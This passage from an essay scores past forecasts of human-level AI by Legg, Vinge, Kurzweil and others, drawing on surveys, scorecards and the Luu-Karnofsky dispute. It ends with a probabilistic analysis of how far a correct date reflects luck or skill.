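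Carl Shulman made the best objection to Legg at the time, in a comment under the post. He argued that other people with similar knowledge disagreed, so Legg needed to explain why they were wrong before he could be 90 per cent sure of an 18-year window. Shulman named Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT researcher who knew both AI and neuroscience and strongly rejected the estimate. Legg answered that very few people followed theoretical neuroscience, AGI and the growth of computing together, and that the few he had asked roughly agreed with him, though he admitted that his choice of whom to ask had probably biased the result. He thought Tenenbaum's field, cognitive science, was unlikely to help.

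Legg's dates were more consistent than his confidence in them. In a 2011 interview he gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050. That December he said his forecast was unchanged, and described it as a log-normal curve with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. Such a curve reaches 90 per cent in about 2036, fourteen years before the date he had given the interviewer.

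That December he also predicted that somebody would build an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, and would solve simple problems it had not met before. By the end of 2019 researchers had built learned systems for each of these abilities, but nobody had combined them. DeepMind, Legg's own company, came close in 2022 with Gato, a single network that could chat, caption pictures, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm, though it could not hear. Legg's predicted date was therefore two or three years too early.

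In 2009 he joked that when AGI arrived, sceptics would deny it. In November 2026 he did not say that it had arrived. According to the news site Digg, he put the chance of "minimal AGI", meaning a system that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do, at 65 per cent before 2028. The year he forecast as most likely has passed, and the mean of his forecast is still two years away.

### Vinge's many paths

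Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He repeated the forecast in 2008, adding the condition that no great catastrophe intervened, and later told a conference of AI researchers that he still held to those dates (Vinge 2010).

His two main reasons were that hardware was still improving as Moravec had projected and that many separate projects might each produce superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build it in a computer, or people might become superhuman through close links with computers. Humanity and its networks might together form a superhuman mind, and so might the billions of small processors embedded in everyday objects. In 2008 he had also listed drugs and other biological improvements to the brain. He considered the breadth of this research one of the strongest arguments for the singularity.

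The arithmetic favours him if the paths are independent. Five paths with a 20 per cent chance each give a chance of

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67 per cent

that at least one succeeds. But nearly all of Vinge's paths needed cheaper computers and better software, so they were likely to succeed or fail together. AI is the only one that has come anywhere near his definition. The others gave him no reason to prefer 2030 to 2060, and for the date he relied on Moravec's hardware trend.

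His forecast remains open until the end of 2030. He chose well in 2010 when he named language translation and self-driving cars as the areas to watch over the next few years.

### Short answers from well-known people

For its 2008 issue on the singularity, *IEEE Spectrum* also asked prominent scientists and business people for their views. The psychologist Steven Pinker saw "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". He said that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it is likely, and cited domed cities and nuclear-powered cars, which never came. He added that processing power does not magically solve every problem, which was a fair criticism of anyone who expected intelligence to follow from hardware alone. His list of failed futures is weaker, because people had also imagined video calls and pocket computers, which now exist.

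Gordon Moore was also a sceptic. He admitted, "I don't know why I feel that way," but then gave quite a good reason. He said that people evolved to do much more than think, and that he did not see how machines would match human fingers even if they became better thinkers. Eighteen years later, machines can prove theorems but are still clumsy at handling objects.

Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and had spent decades modelling human thought on computers, doubted that the singularity would come in the next couple of centuries. He thought life and intelligence were far more complex than believers in the singularity supposed. He later changed his mind, saying in a 2023 interview that successes in chess, Go and translation, followed by the latest language models, had undermined some of his deepest beliefs, and that AI might soon leave people far behind. Hofstadter knew more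 about the subject than Pinker or Moore, but his estimate now looks the least accurate of the three. He expected a long wait because the mind is complex, but engineers did not have to understand that complexity to train a network.

Hawkins expected machines to become more intelligent than people, but he did not expect runaway growth. He argued that intelligence depends mostly on training and experience, and that exponential growth uses up resources. His first reason has held up well, since training takes enormous amounts of data and electricity, and a clever design does not remove that need. Whether that need rules out runaway growth is still an open question.

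In his own article for the issue, Brooks gave the most useful reason of any doubter because he listed the abilities that AI lacked. He said a true AGI would need to recognise objects as well as a two-year-old, use language like a four-year-old, use its hands like a six-year-old and understand people like an eight-year-old. He thought this might take ten years or a hundred, and strongly suspected that it would not happen before 2030. Models have since met his test for language and largely met his test for recognising objects. Robots still can't use their hands as well as a six-year-old, and researchers disagree about whether the test for understanding people has been met. His date may still prove right, and if it does, robots' lack of dexterity will probably be the reason.

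### A survey at the AGI conference

Legg and Vinge were unusual even among enthusiasts. In March 2009, researchers questioned 21 people at a conference on AGI in Washington, DC. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that eleven of them worked or studied at universities, including six PhD students, and that 17 of the 21 were doing AI research. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives their median estimates for when a machine would pass the Turing test: a 10 per cent chance by 2020, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075.

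If GPT-4.5 passed in 2025 by fooling most of its judges, it did so fifteen years before the group's median date. Interpolating between the group's first two dates gives about a one in five chance of a pass by then. The group did better than the academic AI researchers polled at a 2006 conference, 41 per cent of whom said computers would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, while another 41 per cent said they never would. But that was a harder test, and people who attend a conference on AGI have presumably already decided that it is worth pursuing.

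The forecasters' reasons held up less well than their dates. Goertzel and colleagues asked how much sooner AGI would arrive with an extra 100 billion dollars a year in funding, and the estimates moved by only a few years. (A misprint in some questionnaires made it one billion.) Many respondents thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people, and some thought the money would slow progress because scholars would turn to administration. Goertzel and colleagues considered these answers sincere, since the respondents stood to gain from the money. A few people at Google did later invent the transformer, but it took spending on the scale of the proposed funding to show what it could do.

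### Scoring Kurzweil

Kurzweil is the easiest forecaster to score, because *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009 and 2019 in detail. Stuart Armstrong split the predictions into separate statements and asked volunteers to rate them, in random order, as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. Under the instructions listed in *Assessing Kurzweil*, predictions for 2009 had until 2011 to come true, and volunteers were to give vague statements no benefit of the doubt but not mark statements down for being obvious.

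| | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 172 | 105 |
| Volunteers | 9 | 34 |
| Ratings | 531 | 3,078 |
| True or weakly true | 42% | 24% |
| Impossible to decide | 11% | 10% |
| False or weakly false | 46% | 65% |

A second group, who chose which of the 2009 statements to rate, were harsher, rating 30 per cent true and 57 per cent false. Kurzweil himself counted 102 out of 108 as correct or essentially correct. The journalist John Rennie explained part of the difference in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. When a critic pointed out that hardly anyone wore glasses with built-in displays, Kurzweil replied that such glasses existed and that he had never said they would be common.

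The percentages are hard to interpret because the statements overlap. Someone who predicts faster laptops, faster supercomputers and faster phones can get three marks for one prediction about chips. Nobody knows what an ordinary well-informed person would have scored. Of the predictions for 2019, the volunteers gave the highest average mark to the statement that a human underclass would still be an issue.

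Jim Fruchterman, one of the people *IEEE Spectrum* questioned in 2008, thought that futurists in general predicted hardware well and how people would use it badly. Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 fit this pattern. He said a 1,000-dollar computer would perform a trillion calculations per second, and by 2008 a 200-dollar graphics card could do so. But he also expected people to wear computers in their jewellery and to write mostly by dictation.

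By 2019 the hardware claims had failed as well. Kurzweil had predicted that 4,000 dollars in 1999 money, or about 6,000 in 2019 money, would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) puts the error at about a factor of 1,000, based on an Apple desktop computer. That comparison is a little harsh, since 6,000 dollars would have bought five of Nvidia's best gaming cards, which together fell short by a factor of about 300, or 40 in low-precision arithmetic. Kurzweil's forecasts required price-performance to double every ten months between his two dates, but it doubled about every two and a half years.

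Some of Kurzweil's software predictions came true. A reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out that live captions, usable translation apps and the wide use of neural networks had all arrived by about 2020, and that few people in 1999 would have believed neural networks would be widely used. The volunteers who assessed his predictions for 2019 were unanimous about only five, which they marked false. All five concerned lifelike virtual reality, which needed both better equipment and people who wanted to use it.

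Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 most teaching and most meetings would take place at a distance. Both predictions came true for a while a year late, but for a reason unrelated to his theory, because the pandemic closed schools and offices in 2020.

### Luu and Karnofsky on futurists

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether anyone can usefully predict events decades ahead. He had Arb Research score old predictions by three science fiction writers. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, he reported that Isaac Asimov got about half of his right, including some that were far from obvious. Arthur C. Clarke had a similar score with less impressive successes, and Robert Heinlein managed about 35 per cent. Karnofsky rated Kurzweil somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". He thought modern forecasters of AI might well do better, because they work much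 harder at it than these writers did.

Dan Luu, a software engineer, went through the people on Wikipedia's list of futurists and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Taking each prediction as written, he found that Kurzweil got 4 out of 59 right, or 7 per cent. An admirer had claimed 86 per cent for the same list. Patrick Dixon, the most accurate of the futurists Luu could score, got 10 per cent.

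Luu had good grounds for accusing Karnofsky of overstating the science fiction writers' accuracy. The percentages left out near misses, and the scorers had counted some very vague passages as predictions. One prediction scored as "unambiguously right" was a string of questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting.

Luu's criticism of the 2019 scorecard was weaker. Karnofsky had quoted a figure of 12 per cent for Kurzweil's true predictions, which is the share of all ratings that were "true". Luu called this figure meaningless because volunteers had skipped statements, and instead averaged the ratings for each statement, which leaves only three of the 105 close to "true". But most volunteers had rated every statement, and excluding those who skipped some hardly changes the result. Averaging also pulls scores towards the middle. By Luu's method, only 32 statements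 (30 per cent) count as plainly false, whereas about half of all ratings were "false".

Karnofsky and Luu disagree mainly about what futurists are useful for. Karnofsky's looser standard suits someone deciding whether to prepare for powerful AI, who gains something from a forecaster who has the direction right even if the date is wrong by ten years. Luu's standard suits someone who wants to know whether to believe a forecaster's next specific claim.

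Luu also extended the criticism to Cotra's report on AI timelines, which Karnofsky had relied on. The report's estimated chance of transformative AI by 2100 ranged from 34 to 88 per cent depending on how far computing prices fell, and Luu said that people without expertise in chips had made up the price forecast. That forecast was one of the parts of the report that held up.

For comparison, Luu looked at people who had predicted well. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions from 2004 right and most of the others roughly right. Microsoft's leaders foresaw in the 1990s that the web browser would become a more important platform than any operating system. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against people who had made wild claims. He narrowly won his bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, since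 Britain left on 31 January of that year.

Luu found that the good predictors, except Caplan, knew their subjects in detail and examined their own mistakes. The bad ones were very sure of one big idea, such as accelerating growth, and applied it to everything. He admits that he picked the good predictors from memory, which could have biased the result. Detailed knowledge also doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Microsoft's Steve Ballmer had plenty of it when he said that the iPhone had no chance of a significant market share, and so did Hofstadter when he expected human-level AI to take centuries.

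Legg fits Luu's description of a good predictor fairly well, since he knew the research and reviewed his forecasts every year. Kurzweil fits the description of a bad one almost exactly, yet his date for a machine that passes as human looks about as good as Legg's. Kurzweil has bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that such a machine will exist by 2029. He expected it to come from reverse engineering the brain, which researchers have not done.

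### How many good dates luck would produce

Suppose 30 forecasters know nothing and spread their dates evenly over a century. A forecast counts as a hit if it falls within three years of the event, so the window is six years wide and the expected number of hits is

30 × 6 / 100 = 1.8.

If each of the 30 forecasters picks a year at random and has a 6 per cent chance of being right, about two will seem to have foreseen the date. The chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.94³⁰, or 84 per cent. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whom Luu quotes, likewise says that a few experts on politics and economics are bound to be right about the distant future by luck.

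Real forecasters' dates cluster rather than spreading evenly. In Armstrong and Sotala's collection, about a third of the experts put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. If ten of our 30 forecasters had made such a guess in 2009, their dates would fall between 2025 and 2034. An event in the middle of that decade would then give about six of them a hit because of the habit of saying "in about twenty years".

The forecasters of the 2000s with good dates did not reach them independently either. Vinge cited Moravec's hardware trend, and Legg got his start from Kurzweil, who also extrapolated the price of computing. Their agreement is therefore little more evidence than any one of their forecasts. They were closer to making a single bet that human-level AI would come when computers were about as powerful as a brain, and estimates of that power were uncertain enough to move the date by decades.

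### What would show skill

A hit on the date is still some evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one forecaster in 20 has real skill, and that a skilled forecaster gets within three years half the time, compared with 6 per cent for the rest. The chance that a forecaster who got the date right is skilled is then

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.06) = 30 per cent.

Other predictions can raise this 30 per cent a good deal. Suppose the same person also made five separate predictions about how the event would come about, and that a skilled forecaster has a 70 per cent chance of getting each one right and an unskilled one 40 per cent. Getting four of the five right would raise the 30 per cent to 67. Luu used this kind of evidence when he gave Yegge extra credit for being right for his stated reasons. Dixon, by contrast, correctly predicted that software would always have bugs, but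 wrongly thought the cause would be programmers constantly rewriting it for new chips.

Legg does best on this test. He predicted that machine learning would make more progress than research on the cortex, and he noticed what graphics cards could do for neural networks. These predictions were specific, and many experts would have disputed them. They are much better evidence for his judgement about how AI would develop than for his date of 2025, because he chose that date before he had most of these reasons.

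It also matters whether different facts would have changed a forecaster's date. Moravec's date hardly moved in the 1990s because two revisions to his figures cancelled out. Legg kept 2025 for more than a decade. Perhaps the news in that time was always roughly what he had expected, but he never said what would have made him choose 2015 or 2045, so nobody can check.

Legg's record is also hard to judge because some of his predictions came true partly through his own work. The year after the post, he co-founded DeepMind, which spent hundreds of millions of dollars of Google's money combining neural networks with reinforcement learning, much as he had suggested. Its successes with video games and Go helped persuade other companies to invest in AI.
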